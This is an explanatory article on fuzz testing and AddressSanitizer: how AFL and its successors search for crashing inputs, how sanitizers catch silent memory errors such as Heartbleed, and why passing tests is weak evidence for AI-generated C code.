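# Fuzzing for memory-safety flaws and its use in evaluating AI-generated code

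## Memory-safety bugs and why ordinary tests miss them

Fuzzing, or fuzz testing, means running a program on very large numbers of machine-generated inputs and watching for failures. A fuzzer is the tool that generates the inputs, runs the program and records what goes wrong. Security engineers use fuzzers mainly on code in C and C++, the usual languages for operating-system kernels, browsers and other low-level software. Both languages leave the programmer responsible for every access to memory. Mistakes in these accesses produce memory-safety bugs, which let a program read or write memory it should not. *SoK* (Song, Lettner and colleagues, 2018), a survey of tools for catching such errors, ranks these bugs among the most severe security vulnerabilities.

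AI models now write code in these languages too, whether a few lines, a patch or a whole program. Usually the only evidence offered for that code is that it passes its tests. This is weaker evidence against memory-safety bugs than it seems, as a four-line function can show.

### Eight bytes and an unchecked copy

```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char buffer[8];
    strcpy(buffer, name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buffer);
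}
```

The second line reserves eight bytes of memory. The third copies the name into them one character at a time, up to and including the zero byte that marks the end of a string in C. `strcpy` doesn't check how much room there is. "Ada" needs four bytes and fits. A name of twenty letters needs twenty-one, so the last thirteen bytes are written to whatever memory follows the buffer, an error called a buffer overflow.

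Meta uses nearly the same function to introduce AutoPatchBench, its benchmark for AI systems that repair bugs. In Meta's version, an overlong input causes a segmentation fault, meaning the operating system stops the program for trying to access memory it isn't allowed to use. The repair is to copy at most seven characters and then explicitly write the terminating zero.

A use after free goes wrong in a different way.

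```c
char *note = malloc(8);    // ask for eight bytes
strcpy(note, "hello");
free(note);                // give them back
printf("%s\n", note);      // read them anyway
```

Every access here stays inside the eight bytes, but by the last line the program has freed that memory, and another part of the program may be using it. The variable `note` still holds the old address, which makes it a dangling pointer. *CUP* (2017), a paper on protecting C programs, notes that such an access need not cause a segmentation fault, because a new object may be at the same address. The program then reads or overwrites the new object's data, and the hardware detects no invalid access.

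Researchers call overflows spatial errors, and they call using memory after freeing it, or freeing it twice, temporal errors. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), a thesis on a hardware defence, adds a third category for reading memory that the program has never filled, which may still hold data from earlier use. *DualGuard* (2026) counts that case as a temporal error instead. *DualGuard* also ranks spatial errors among the most prevalent and most reliably exploitable software flaws, even though programmers have known about the dangers of `strcpy` for decades.

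### Undefined behaviour

In C, writing past the end of an array is undefined behaviour, meaning behaviour on which the language standard "imposes no requirements". The program may crash, keep running, or do something stranger, and a compiler that allows any of these still conforms to the standard.

C's lack of mandatory bounds checks is mostly deliberate. In *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft for the C standards committee, Svoboda considers a program that writes to element number 42 of a five-element array. A language could report an error, exit or enlarge the array, but each choice requires checking every access and recording every array's size. The designers of C wanted a language that was fast and easy to implement, so C does not require the check and relies on the programmer to keep the index in range.

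Svoboda then distinguishes the case where the program reads the index from the user. This is bad form, but the program is well defined until somebody types a number outside the range. A test suite that uses only indices from 0 to 4 therefore misses the defect, because the program's behavior is undefined only on inputs the suite does not contain.

Optimising compilers make the problem worse, because they may assume that an index is in range, as C requires, and delete later code that would matter only if it were not. A well-known example is the check `if (x + 1 > x)`, which programmers use to try to detect signed integer overflow. That overflow is itself undefined, so the compiler may treat the condition as always true and remove the check. Svoboda adds that such bugs often stay hidden at the lower optimisation levels developers use while writing and debugging, and so "can bypass many tests".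 The C committee is reducing the problem. In *Ghosts and Demons*, Uecker (2026) reviewed about 150 kinds of undefined behaviour and counted 36 for which the committee had voted a remedy into the next version of C by March 2026.

A test can also trigger the error and still pass. A unit test calls one function on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. If a test calls `greet` with "Margaret", the eight letters and the terminating zero take up nine bytes, so the zero lands one byte past the end of the buffer. If nothing else uses that byte, `printf` still reads the zero and prints "Hello, Margaret". The output is correct, so the test passes despite the out-of-bounds write. If the byte belongs to another variable, the greeting may still be correct, and the damage will appear later, in a part of the program that this test doesn't check.

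Ordinary tests can miss memory-safety bugs for two reasons. They include only the inputs that somebody thought to write down, and they check only the program's results, which a stray write often doesn't change. Fuzzing addresses the first problem by generating many more inputs. To catch errors that don't change the results, testers add a sanitizer, a set of compiler-inserted checks that stop the program and print a report when it makes an invalid memory access.

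### Bugs, crashes and flaws that an attacker can use

People who discuss fuzzing results often confuse bugs, crashes, and exploitable flaws. A bug is a defect in the code that exists whether or not anyone runs the program. A crash is an event in a particular run. An exploitable flaw is a bug that an attacker can use, for example to read secrets or gain privileges.

The "Margaret" overflow doesn't crash the program, and quite possibly an attacker couldn't use it either. Compilers often leave unused padding between variables, and writing there does no harm. Song and colleagues point out that a defence running in a finished product should let such a write pass, since users prefer a program that keeps working. A testing tool should still report it, because the same bug might do harm on another input.

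A serious flaw can also leave the program running without a crash. In an example from a survey by Song and colleagues, a record holds a seven-byte name followed directly by a flag that records whether the user is an administrator. Copying eight bytes into the name overwrites the flag. The program touches only memory that it owns, so the operating system doesn't stop it, and it keeps running with the wrong administrator status for the user. According to the same survey, a use after free is dangerous when an attacker can control what fills the memory that the program freed.

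Counting bugs is difficult because one bug can have a huge number of crashing inputs, which are inputs that trigger a failure (papers on patching call each one a proof of concept, or PoC). In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) fuzzed cxxfilt, a small utility for C++ programmers, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs that a popular fuzzer's own method of removing duplicates had classed as distinct. When they applied the fixes that the program's developers had made since that version, nine patches stopped all of the crashes.

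Deciding whether a crash reveals an exploitable flaw takes judgement, and doing so for many crashes requires a rule of thumb. ClusterFuzz, Google's system for running fuzzers on many machines, uses a crash's type to determine its severity. Google's *Glossary* lists overflows, use-after-free errors and double frees among the types that mark a security vulnerability. That is a sensible presumption, but the type alone does not show that anyone could exploit the error.

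### The parts of a fuzzing run

Klees and colleagues describe a loop that most modern fuzzers follow. The fuzzer starts with a set of sample inputs called a corpus, such as a few small image files for a graphics library. It picks one, changes it at random, runs the program on the result, and keeps the changed input if the run was interesting. In coverage-guided fuzzing, a run is interesting if the program executes code that no earlier input had reached. The fuzzer repeats these steps until it meets its goal or runs out of time.

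A fuzzer produces raw bytes, but the code under test may expect a string, an image or a series of function calls. A small program called the harness passes the bytes to the code in a form it can use. In *libFuzzer*, which comes with LLVM's Clang compiler, the harness is a single function that receives an array of bytes and its length. A harness for `greet` would add a zero byte to the end of the input and call the function. According to LLVM's documentation, a harness must tolerate any input, including empty, huge or malformed input, and should ideally be fast and behave the same way each time it receives the same bytes. When a run fails, libFuzzer saves the input to disk so a developer can replay the failure.

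In testing, an oracle is the check that decides whether a run has failed. It may look for a crash, a sanitizer report or a wrong output. The classic fuzzing oracle is very crude, since it passes any program that doesn't crash or hang. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter, gives the example of a Java compiler that would pass even if it printed the Gettysburg Address in Latin instead of compiling the program. This oracle works on almost any program because it needs no description of what the program is for. But a run that finds no failure shows only that no input the fuzzer tried triggered the oracle in use, which is far from showing that the program is correct.

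Differential testing can catch wrong outputs without the tester working out the right ones in advance. The tester gives the same input to two or more programs that should agree and treats any difference as a possible bug. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker DIGITAL did this with C compilers. "A crash is never the right answer", McKeeman wrote, but to judge any other result the tester needs an oracle, and a second compiler can serve as one with little extra effort. A machine can then run millions of tests, and people need to look only at those where the results differ.

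Differential testing needs a comparable program, and it produces false alarms because two compilers may disagree and both be right where C leaves behaviour undefined. When McKeeman's team found a difference, they regenerated the test with checks around each arithmetic operation, ran it again, and discarded it if the test program had broken the rules of the language.

### Miller's experiment

Weinberg (2017), in *fuzz testing and fuzz history*, recalled that in the 1950s he and every programmer he knew tested programs on decks of punch cards taken from the trash. Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, gave fuzzing its name and did the first systematic study of it. On a stormy night in the autumn of 1988, he was working from home over a telephone line, and the weather kept inserting stray characters into his commands. He expected the noise but was surprised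 that it crashed standard Unix programs.

Miller made the puzzle a project in his graduate course on operating systems. Three teams tried it, and only Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So succeeded. They wrote a program called `fuzz` that produced streams of random characters, from 1,000 to 100,000 bytes long in the main tests. They fed these to 88 utilities, including editors, compilers and command shells, across seven versions of Unix. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) reported that between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung on six of the systems. They had tried only one program on the seventh. The paper appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 1990.

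The team also traced the failures to their causes where they had the source code. One of the most common was a loop that ran through an array without checking for its end, which is essentially the `strcpy` mistake. The same bug did not always cause a crash. Some programs followed a null pointer, an address that refers to nothing. This crashed the program at once on a Sun 4 workstation, but a VAX allowed the access and read whatever was at address zero. In other cases a stray pointer overwrote data or even code, and Miller and colleagues remarked that nobody could predict when the effects of such an error would appear.

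One of the systems, IBM's AIX 1.1, had been through commercial product testing, and 12 of the 49 utilities tried on it still failed. The team concluded from this that random input finds errors that traditional testing does not easily find. A single product is thin support for so general a claim. AIX did have the lowest failure rate of the six systems, so the commercial testing may have helped, though clearly not much.

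The same crude method still worked thirty years later. In *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2020) used it to make 9 of 74 utilities fail on Linux (12%), 12 of 76 on MacOS (16%) and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD (19%). Loops that overran their arrays were still a frequent cause, and some of the bugs had been in the code for years. The team also tested 14 utilities rewritten in Rust, a language designed to prevent most pointer and array errors, and three of them hung.

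All of these utilities had been in daily use for a long time. Generated code often has far less use behind it. It compiles, passes a test suite and, if it is a patch, stops the program from crashing on the input that used to crash it. After checking AI-written patches more thoroughly, Meta judged that building and no longer crashing were "not good enough signals" of a correct repair. What does more fuzzing reveal about generated code that has passed its short tests?

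## How the fuzzer AFL searches for crashing inputs

Miller's `fuzz` sent a program random characters and didn't use the results of one run to choose the input for the next. Most random input fails a program's first few checks, so the code behind those checks rarely runs. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in November 2013, records which parts of the program each input reaches (its coverage) and builds new inputs from those that reach new code. Earlier fuzzers had also used coverage this way, but AFL worked well with almost no setup, and many later fuzzers borrow its design.

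Zalewski explains AFL's design in *Technical Details*, a document that the successor project AFL++ still hosts. He calls AFL "a collection of hacks" that proved effective in practice, and names speed, reliability and ease of use as its only real principles. Many of AFL's constants have no deeper justification.

### Recording a path through the program

A compiler divides a program into basic blocks, which are stretches of code that run from start to finish without a jump. A move from one block to another is an edge. When a developer compiles a program with AFL's tools, they insert a little extra code at each branch, a step called instrumentation. The inserted code amounts to three lines:

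```c
cur_location = <random number fixed at compile time>;
shared_mem[cur_location ^ prev_location]++;
prev_location = cur_location >> 1;
```

Each block has its own random number. `shared_mem` is the coverage map, a 64-kilobyte array of one-byte counters that the program shares with the fuzzer. The second line XORs (`^`) the current block's number with the stored number of the previous block, which gives a 1 in each bit where they differ and a 0 where they agree. It then adds one to the counter at the resulting index. The third line shifts the current number one bit to the right and stores it for the next block.

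The shift lets AFL tell a move from one block to another apart from the reverse move. Suppose block A has the four-bit number 1100 and block B has 1010. Going from A to B gives 1010 XOR 0110, which is 1100, so counter 12 goes up. Going from B to A gives 1100 XOR 0101, which is 1001, so counter 9 goes up. Without the shift, both moves would give 0110 and raise counter 6. Any block that jumped back to itself would give zero, so all such loops would share one counter. The shift seems to have been an afterthought, since the third line didn't have it when Zalewski (2014) described the code to AFL's mailing list in *implementation porn for the morbidly curious*.

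AFL counts edges because a list of visited blocks doesn't show the order in which they ran. Runs through A, B, C, D, E and A, B, D, C, E visit the same five blocks but share only one edge. Zalewski argues that security flaws come from unexpected transitions more often than from reaching a new block.

Two edges can share a counter, so a new edge may look like an old one. Zalewski puts the share of colliding edges at 0.75% for a program with 1,000 branches, 7% for 10,000 and 30% for 50,000. A bigger map would have fewer collisions but take longer to read, and AFL has to read the whole map after every run. The 64-kilobyte map fits in the processor's fast cache memory, and reading it takes microseconds.

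### Which inputs AFL keeps

After each run, AFL sorts the count for every edge into one of eight buckets. Counts of one, two and three have a bucket each. The other five buckets cover increasingly wide ranges, starting with 4 to 7 and 8 to 15 and ending with everything from 128 up. AFL keeps the input if the run took an edge that no earlier run had taken, or if it put an edge's count in a bucket that was new for that edge. Otherwise it discards the input. AFL can therefore keep an input because an edge was taken twice instead of once, but not because a loop ran 48 times instead of 47, since those two counts share a bucket.

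Three runs from Zalewski's document show the effect:

1. A → B → C → D → E
2. A → B → C → A → E
3. A → B → C → A → B → C → A → B → C → D → E

The second run adds the edges C→A and A→E, so AFL keeps its input. The third follows a very different path but contains no new edge, so a rule based on edges alone would discard its input. Such a rule limits how many inputs the fuzzer keeps, which matters because a program with loops has a practically unlimited number of distinct paths. AFL's full rule also uses the buckets, so it keeps a few inputs that add no new edge. It keeps the third input because that run takes A→B three times, which neither of the others did.

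AFL uses eight buckets because a byte has eight bits. Giving each bucket one bit lets AFL check for new program behavior with a few fast operations. *Same Coverage, Less Bloat* (2022), a paper on faster fuzzing, notes that more buckets would detect subtler changes in loops, fewer would allow more runs per second, and the best balance for finding bugs was still unclear.

Zalewski tested the value of each kind of feedback on GNU patch, which applies a list of edits, called a diff, to a file. Each version of the fuzzer started from a dummy text file and had to discover the diff format.

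| Feedback | Blocks reached | Edges reached | Best input produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 228 | 265 | First four bytes of a diff |
| Blocks | 855 | 1,130 | Almost-valid diff |
| Edges | 1,452 | 2,070 | Diff with one chunk of edits |
| Edges and hit counts | 1,765 | 2,597 | Diff with four chunks of edits |

Fuzzing with any sort of feedback works far better than blind fuzzing. The advantage of hit counts over plain edges is much smaller, and it comes from one session on one program. In a larger test, Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues (2022, *Registered Report*) compared AFL with and without hit counts on 25 programs with known bugs, running each for 23 hours and repeating the experiment 20 times. To their surprise, the version without hit counts scored higher on average for bugs found, 88.09 against 74.36 on a 100-point scale.

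The results behind that average varied widely between programs. AFL with hit counts found more bugs on six of the programs and fewer on five, but only two of the six wins and four of the five losses were statistically significant. On another 22 programs, which the team scored by coverage, AFL scored slightly higher with hit counts (99.63) than without them (97.99). Fioraldi and colleagues suspect that on some programs hit counts fill the corpus with near-duplicate inputs, which take up time the fuzzer could spend near unexplored code. They recommend running both versions side by side.

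The evidence was stronger for AFL's broader rule of keeping any input that produces new coverage. When the team replaced it with a rule that kept only inputs with a higher overall coverage score, AFL's average for bugs found fell from 83.32 to 70.17.

### Changing an input

AFL starts with deterministic changes to the input. It flips bits in order, from one to 32 at a time, then adds and subtracts integers up to 35 at each position. Next, it overwrites parts of the input with values that often cause trouble, such as 0, −1 and the largest integer that fits. A crashing input from this stage usually differs from a harmless one in a single small spot, which makes the bug easier to find. If changing some bytes doesn't affect the program's path, AFL can skip them in the remaining deterministic steps.

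In the next stage, called havoc, AFL picks between 2 and 128 random changes and applies them on top of one another at random places in the input. Besides the earlier kinds of change, havoc can insert, delete or overwrite blocks of bytes, so the input can grow or shrink.

As a last resort, when a full pass through the corpus turns up nothing new, AFL splices part of one input with part of another and applies havoc to the result. This could combine, for example, an unusual header from one image with unusual pixel data from another. According to its *Changelog*, AFL++ switched splicing off by default in version 4.31c because research had found it counterproductive. AFL++ now uses it only after two passes without finding anything new.

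With minor exceptions, AFL doesn't try to work out which byte controls which branch. It changes inputs blindly and guides the search almost entirely by choosing which results to keep. This only works if it can try a great many inputs, so much of AFL's engineering is about speed. To avoid repeating the loading and setup for every input, AFL starts the program once, pauses it at the first instrumented function, and clones the paused process for each new input. This usually makes fast programs run 1.5 to 2 times as quickly. AFL also stops any run that takes more than about five times as long as normal.

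### Choosing which input to change next

The corpus for a typical program grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs. AFL goes through them in the order it found them but skips most of them. To decide which to skip, it gives each input a score based on running time and file size, with faster and smaller inputs scoring lower, and finds the lowest-scoring input for every edge in the map. It then goes through the edges one by one and adds the lowest-scoring input for any edge that its selection doesn't yet cover. The selected inputs, called favoured inputs, together cover every known edge and usually make up a tenth to a fifth of the corpus.

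While any favoured inputs have yet to be fuzzed, AFL skips 99% of the others. Once all the favoured inputs have been fuzzed, it skips 95% of the non-favoured inputs that it has already fuzzed and 75% of those that it hasn't. AFL also trims each input before fuzzing it, by cutting out pieces and checking that the coverage stays the same, because random changes to a smaller file are more likely to hit bytes that matter.

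AFL also decides how many random changes to make to the input it has picked. Inputs that run quickly get up to three times the normal number, and slow ones get as few as a tenth. AFL makes more changes to inputs that cover a lot of code, to recent finds, and to inputs at the end of a long chain of successful changes, which blind fuzzing would have been unlikely to reach. *Fuzzing in the 2020s* (Fioraldi, 2023), a doctoral thesis that completed the experiments on AFL's design, found that choosing the number at random often worked better than following these rules.

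AFL saves a crashing input separately if the crash looks new, meaning that its path includes an edge that no earlier crash had taken or lacks an edge that all earlier crashes had taken. Many paths can lead to the same faulty line, which is why Klees and colleagues found so many supposedly distinct crashes in cxxfilt.

### Guessing a four-byte signature

Files in many formats begin with a fixed sequence of bytes called a signature. Linux executables, for example, use the ELF format, whose files start with the byte 7f (in hexadecimal) followed by the letters E, L and F. A program that reads such files normally rejects a file without the signature at once, so a fuzzer that can't produce the signature tests almost none of the program's code.

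Four bytes have 2³² possible values, so a fuzzer that guesses all four at random succeeds once in about 4.3 billion tries. At a thousand runs per second, that takes about 50 days on average. Now suppose that the program checks one byte at a time:

```c
if (in[0] == 0x7f)
    if (in[1] == 'E')
        if (in[2] == 'L')
            if (in[3] == 'F')
                parse(in);
```

Each correct byte takes the program across a new edge, and a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the input that reached it. Suppose a simple fuzzer always takes its best four-byte input so far and sets one random byte to a random value. To make progress, it must pick the right position, a chance of 1 in 4, and the right value, a chance of 1 in 256, so each step takes 1,024 tries on average. If all four bytes are wrong at the start, the fuzzer needs four such steps, or about 4,096 tries, which takes roughly four seconds at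 the same speed.

Real fuzzers choose from a wider range of changes, so their numbers differ, but the effect is easy to reproduce. LLVM's documentation for libFuzzer includes a function that checks for the three characters "HI!" one at a time and crashes if all three match. Blind guessing would need about 16.8 million tries. Starting with no sample inputs, libFuzzer last reports progress at run 1,832, and its next message reports the crash.

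A small change to the program removes all of this help:

```c
uint32_t sig;
memcpy(&sig, in, 4);       // treat four bytes as one number
if (sig == 0x464c457f)     // the same signature, last byte first
    parse(in);
```

The check accepts the same files as before, but it now uses one comparison and one branch. An input with three correct bytes takes the same path as an input with none, so the fuzzer doesn't keep it. The simple fuzzer that changes one byte at a time can now never pass the check from an input with four wrong bytes, because it would have to keep a partly correct input along the way. A fuzzer would have to get all four bytes right in a single try, and the odds of that are again one in 4.3 billion.

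### Getting past the comparison

The oldest remedy is a dictionary, a list of byte sequences that matter in the format. If the user lists the ELF signature, AFL inserts it as a unit, and writes it over existing bytes, at positions throughout the input. These include the start of the file, where the signature belongs, so a few runs may be enough. AFL can also build a dictionary itself. When flipping any byte in a short run changes the program's path in the same way, those bytes probably belong to a fixed value, so AFL adds them to the dictionary. This only works if some input already contains the value. Dictionaries also help with text formats. Given the keywords of SQL or JavaScript, AFL combines them at random, keeps the combinations that reach new code, and gradually assembles valid statements.

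Comparison splitting needs no list, because it rewrites the program to compare one byte at a time. A set of compiler extensions called LAF-Intel does this, which turns the second version of the signature check back into something like the first and lowers the simple fuzzer's expected number of tries to about 4,096 again. *AFL++* (Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps. LAF-Intel first splits "greater than or equal" into separate tests for "greater" and "equal", then handles the sign of signed numbers separately, and finally splits the remaining comparisons into single bytes. It also splits calls that compare text with a string known when the program is compiled into single-byte comparisons.

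Comparison logging records the values that a program compares as it runs. Suppose an input starts with the bytes 9c 03 d1 5a, and the program compares them with 7f 45 4c 46, the ELF signature. The fuzzer reads both values from the log, searches the input for the first, and replaces it with the second, so the next run passes the check. RedQueen, the fuzzer that introduced this version of the technique, first replaces as much of the input as it can with random bytes without changing the coverage, because a value such as 00 00 00 00 might occur in hundreds of places in a file, while a random one will probably occur only once. AFL++'s version is called CmpLog.

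Comparison logging fails when the program transforms the input before comparing it, since the logged value then doesn't appear in the file. Checksums are a common case. A PNG image stores a checksum for each chunk of data, so almost any change to the data makes the stored value wrong. RedQueen disables checks that look like checksums while it searches, and afterwards tries to repair the stored checksums in inputs worth keeping. The simpler solution, which LLVM recommends, is for developers to build a version of the program for fuzzing with such checks turned off.

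### libFuzzer, Honggfuzz and AFL++

AFL is no longer under development. According to AFL's *ChangeLog*, version 2.52b came out in November 2017, and the next version, released in July 2019, made no functional changes. Google later archived the public repository, which was last changed in July 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms' *american fuzzy lop*. Three other fuzzers use the same basic loop.

libFuzzer removes the cost of creating processes. AFL normally clones the program for each input, whereas a developer links libFuzzer into the same program as the code under test, and it calls the harness again and again within one process. The price is less isolation. Data left in memory by one run can affect the next, and by default the first crash ends the session. libFuzzer also uses logged comparisons to guide its changes. An optional mode goes further and counts how many bits differ between the two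 sides of a comparison, treating each new count as new coverage. In the signature example, an input that is wrong in 15 bits would then look like progress over one that is wrong in 16. This can halve the speed and make the corpus several times larger. libFuzzer's original authors have moved on to another fuzzer, Centipede. LLVM still promises fixes for important bugs but tells users not to expect major new features.

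Honggfuzz runs many processes and threads at once. It can read coverage from tracing hardware built into Intel processors as well as from instrumentation. It also monitors the program through the operating system's debugging interface, which lets it detect crashes that the program would otherwise intercept and hide. Its developers were still merging changes in mid-2026.

AFL++ is AFL's direct successor. Its developers started it after AFL had gone 18 months without maintenance, while outside patches and academic variants accumulated. They combined many of these in one tool, including LAF-Intel, a reworked RedQueen, and AFLFast, which spends more effort on paths that few inputs take. AFL's one-byte counters return to zero after 256 hits, so an edge taken exactly 256 times looks as if the program never took it. Among other fixes, AFL++ makes the counter skip zero. Stopping the counter at 255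 instead made the fuzzer perform worse in the developers' tests. Red Hat Bugzilla's *Bug 2425505* (2025) lists AFL++ 4.35c as the latest release in late December 2025, and the Linux distribution Fedora packaged it in January 2026.

The AFL++ developers could compare many techniques fairly because one tool contained them all. They found that each technique helped on some programs and hurt on others, so it is hard to predict which settings will suit an unfamiliar program.

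### What coverage does not measure

Coverage tells a fuzzer which code has run. Whether that code fails often depends on the values it was working with, and these may leave no trace in the coverage map. Consider a program that takes two bytes from its input, `x` and `y`, each from 0 to 255:

```c
char grid[65000];
grid[x * y] = 1;
```

The write goes out of bounds only when both bytes are 255, which gives an index of 65,025. The next-largest product, 64,770, is safe. All 65,536 possible pairs run the same code, so coverage is complete after the first run and can't show AFL that 254 and 255 are closer to the failing pair than 0 and 0. AFL would probably find this bug anyway, but only because its list of values that often trigger bugs includes −1, which a byte stores as 255. If the failing pair were two unremarkable four-byte numbers, AFL would have to search 2⁶⁴ pairs with nothing to guide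 it.

Fioraldi calls coverage a necessary but not sufficient condition for finding bugs. His thesis presents InvsCov, a tool that runs a program on ordinary inputs and learns relationships that normally hold between its variables, such as one number always being smaller than another. It then treats an input that breaks one of these relationships as new, even if the input reaches no new code. InvsCov found two vulnerabilities in a library that Google's OSS-Fuzz service was already fuzzing every day. However, a fuzzer can't track values in full detail. A program has vastly more combinations of values than edges, and a fuzzer that kept an input for each combination would have too many to work through, as would one that kept an input for every path.

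More coverage doesn't guarantee finding more bugs. In the experiment that replaced AFL's rule for keeping inputs, the version that used only an overall score did much worse on average. But on PHP, the interpreter for a widely used web language, it found the most bugs while its coverage hardly grew. Fioraldi and colleagues think that the bugs were in code that the starting inputs already reached, behind conditions that took many attempts to satisfy. This version kept testing that code, while the others moved on to new parts of a very large program.

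An input can also reach the failing state without AFL detecting it. For example, AFL might test `greet`, the function with the eight-byte buffer, starting with the name "Ada" and later trying "Margaret", which overflows the buffer by one byte. The C library does the copying, and AFL normally doesn't instrument the library, so the run takes the same edges as before. If the extra byte does no damage, the program doesn't crash and AFL discards the input. If the programmer had written the copying loop by hand, the eight letters would have moved the loop's count into the 8–15 bucket, and AFL would have kept "Margaret" as an interesting input, but still wouldn't have reported an error.

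## How AddressSanitizer exposes silent memory errors such as Heartbleed

AddressSanitizer (ASan), which Google released in May 2011, catches the one-byte overflow in `greet` that AFL alone would miss. When a developer turns it on with a compiler option, the compiler inserts a check before the program's memory reads and writes. Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues explained how the checks work and measured their overhead in *AddressSanitizer* (2012).

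### One shadow byte for every eight bytes

ASan tracks which bytes the program may use at any moment. It stores this information in shadow memory, a separate area that takes up one-eighth of the program's address space. Each byte of shadow memory describes eight bytes of ordinary memory, called a word.

Memory allocators normally return addresses that are multiples of eight, so an object starts at the beginning of an eight-byte word. If its size isn't a multiple of eight, it ends partway through one. A word therefore has only nine possible states, because its first *k* bytes are usable and the rest are not, with *k* from 0 to 8. One shadow byte can represent any of them, and ASan uses the remaining values to record why a word is unusable.

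| Shadow byte | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The program may use all eight bytes |
| 1 to 7 | The program may use only that many bytes, counted from the start of the word |
| Negative | The program may use none of them; the exact value gives the reason, such as freed memory |

To find the right shadow byte, the inserted code does one shift and one addition:

```c
shadow_address = (address >> 3) + offset;
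```

Shifting an address three bits to the right divides it by eight and drops the remainder, so all eight addresses in a word lead to the same shadow byte. The offset is a constant that puts shadow memory in a region the program doesn't otherwise use. For an access of one, two or four bytes, the check is then:

```c
k = *shadow_address;
if (k != 0 && (address & 7) + size > k)
    report_and_stop();
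```

The expression `address & 7` keeps the last three bits of the address, which give the position within the word, from 0 to 7. For an eight-byte access, the code only has to check that the shadow byte is zero.

Suppose a program allocates 13 bytes. The first eight fill one word, whose shadow byte is 0. The remaining five occupy the start of the next word, whose shadow byte is 5. Offsets count from zero, so the last valid byte is at offset 12.

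| Access | Shadow byte | Position + size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 byte at offset 7 | 0 | Not needed | Allowed |
| 1 byte at offset 12 | 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 | Allowed |
| 1 byte at offset 13 | 5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | Program stops |
| 4 bytes at offset 12 | 5 | 4 + 4 = 8 | Program stops |
| 1 byte at offset 16 | Negative | 0 + 1 = 1 | Program stops |

Reading offset 13 is a one-byte error, and ASan catches it because 6 exceeds 5. The last row assumes that the memory after the second word is off limits. The shadow byte there is negative, so the same comparison works because any positive sum exceeds it. Microsoft's compiler uses the same encoding and check, according to Microsoft's *asan shadow bytes*.

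### Redzones and the quarantine

If another object started at offset 16, its bytes would be usable, so the check would let a long overflow continue into it. ASan therefore surrounds objects with gaps called redzones, which it marks as unusable, or "poisons". It replaces `malloc`, the standard function for allocating memory, with a version that reserves extra space for the redzones. For variables inside a function, the compiler adds the redzones, and the program poisons them each time it enters the function and clears them when it leaves.

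In `greet`, the eight letters of "Margaret" fill the buffer, and the terminating zero falls on the first byte of a redzone. The copying is done by `strcpy`, a C library function that normally contains no inserted checks. ASan therefore intercepts common library functions and checks the memory they are about to use.

Bigger redzones catch accesses that are farther out of bounds but use more memory. The default on the heap, the area that `malloc` manages, was 128 bytes in 2012. *Tech-ASan* (2025), a paper on reducing the overhead of the checks, gives a range of 16 to 2,048 bytes, depending on the size of the object. Serebryany and colleagues found no additional bugs in Google's Chromium browser when they raised the size above their default.

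ASan detects a use after free by delaying reuse of the freed memory. When the program frees an object, ASan poisons all of it and puts it in a quarantine, a queue that holds 256 megabytes by default. The allocator can't hand out that memory again until more recently freed objects have pushed it out of the queue. In the earlier `note` example, the freed memory is still in quarantine when the last line reads it, so ASan reports the read.

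The report gives the type of error, the line of code and the position of the bad address relative to the nearest object. For a use after free, it also lists the function calls that led to the allocation and to the free. ASan stores this history in the redzone before the object and in the freed object itself, since the program shouldn't be using either.

After reporting an error, ASan ends the run. According to LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation, this forces developers to fix the bug and makes the compiled code about 5% smaller and faster. It also prevents later reports that could mislead, since a memory error leaves the program in an inconsistent state. But one bug can hide another, which *ASanity*, a workshop paper on these early exits, calls "bug shadowing". For example, if an input causes a small out-of-bounds read and would later cause a dangerous write, the developer sees only the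 read.

False alarms from ASan are very rare. Serebryany and colleagues say it has none, after they fixed a few that came up during development. According to LLVM's documentation, however, an additional check on C++ containers can misfire if the developer has compiled only part of a program with ASan. For the main checks, the documentation advises anyone who suspects a false alarm to look again.

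### What the checks cost and what they found

Serebryany and colleagues measured ASan's overhead on SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of programs for comparing computers. ASan made the C and C++ programs 73% slower on average and multiplied their total memory use by 3.37. Two text-processing programs that allocate memory constantly took about 2.6 times as long. They set the quarantine to zero, used 32-byte redzones and turned off the recording of function calls at each allocation, so the default settings add somewhat more overhead.

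Later figures show a bigger slowdown. LLVM's documentation now lists 2x as typical. *PTSan* (Davis, Lahtinen and Gordon, 2026), which presents a competing sanitizer, measured AddressSanitizer's slowdown at 117.4% on the newer SPEC CPU 2017 programs. Memory use was 3.33 times the normal amount, about the same as in 2012.

A slowdown reduces the number of inputs a fuzzer can test in a given time. If a program normally allows 1,000 runs per second, a 73% slowdown leaves about 580, and a 117% slowdown leaves about 460. This is usually worthwhile because the fuzzer can then detect errors that it would otherwise miss on every run. Valgrind, an older tool, makes programs run about 20 times slower, which would leave only about 50 runs per second. It needs no recompilation and detects some errors that ASan doesn't, but it misses most overflows of variables outside the heap.

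In its first ten months of use on Chromium, ASan found more than 300 previously unknown bugs in the browser and the libraries it uses, including 210 uses of freed heap memory and 73 heap overflows. The two main sources of reports were fuzzing and the browser's existing unit tests, some of which had presumably been passing despite triggering memory errors. ASan also found three bugs in the SPEC CPU2006 programs, which people had been running on the same inputs for years.

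### Heartbleed

Heartbleed, the most famous of these silent memory errors, was a bug in OpenSSL, a library that many web servers use to encrypt connections. TLS, the protocol for these connections, has an optional "heartbeat" message that one side sends to check that the other is still there. The message contains some data and a number giving the data's length, and the receiver sends the same data back. OpenSSL did not check that the number was correct, so if it was too large, OpenSSL read past the end of the message and included whatever was in that memory in the reply.

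An attacker could therefore read parts of a server's memory while the server kept running normally. The bug was introduced in OpenSSL 1.0.1 in March 2012 and became public on 7 April 2014.

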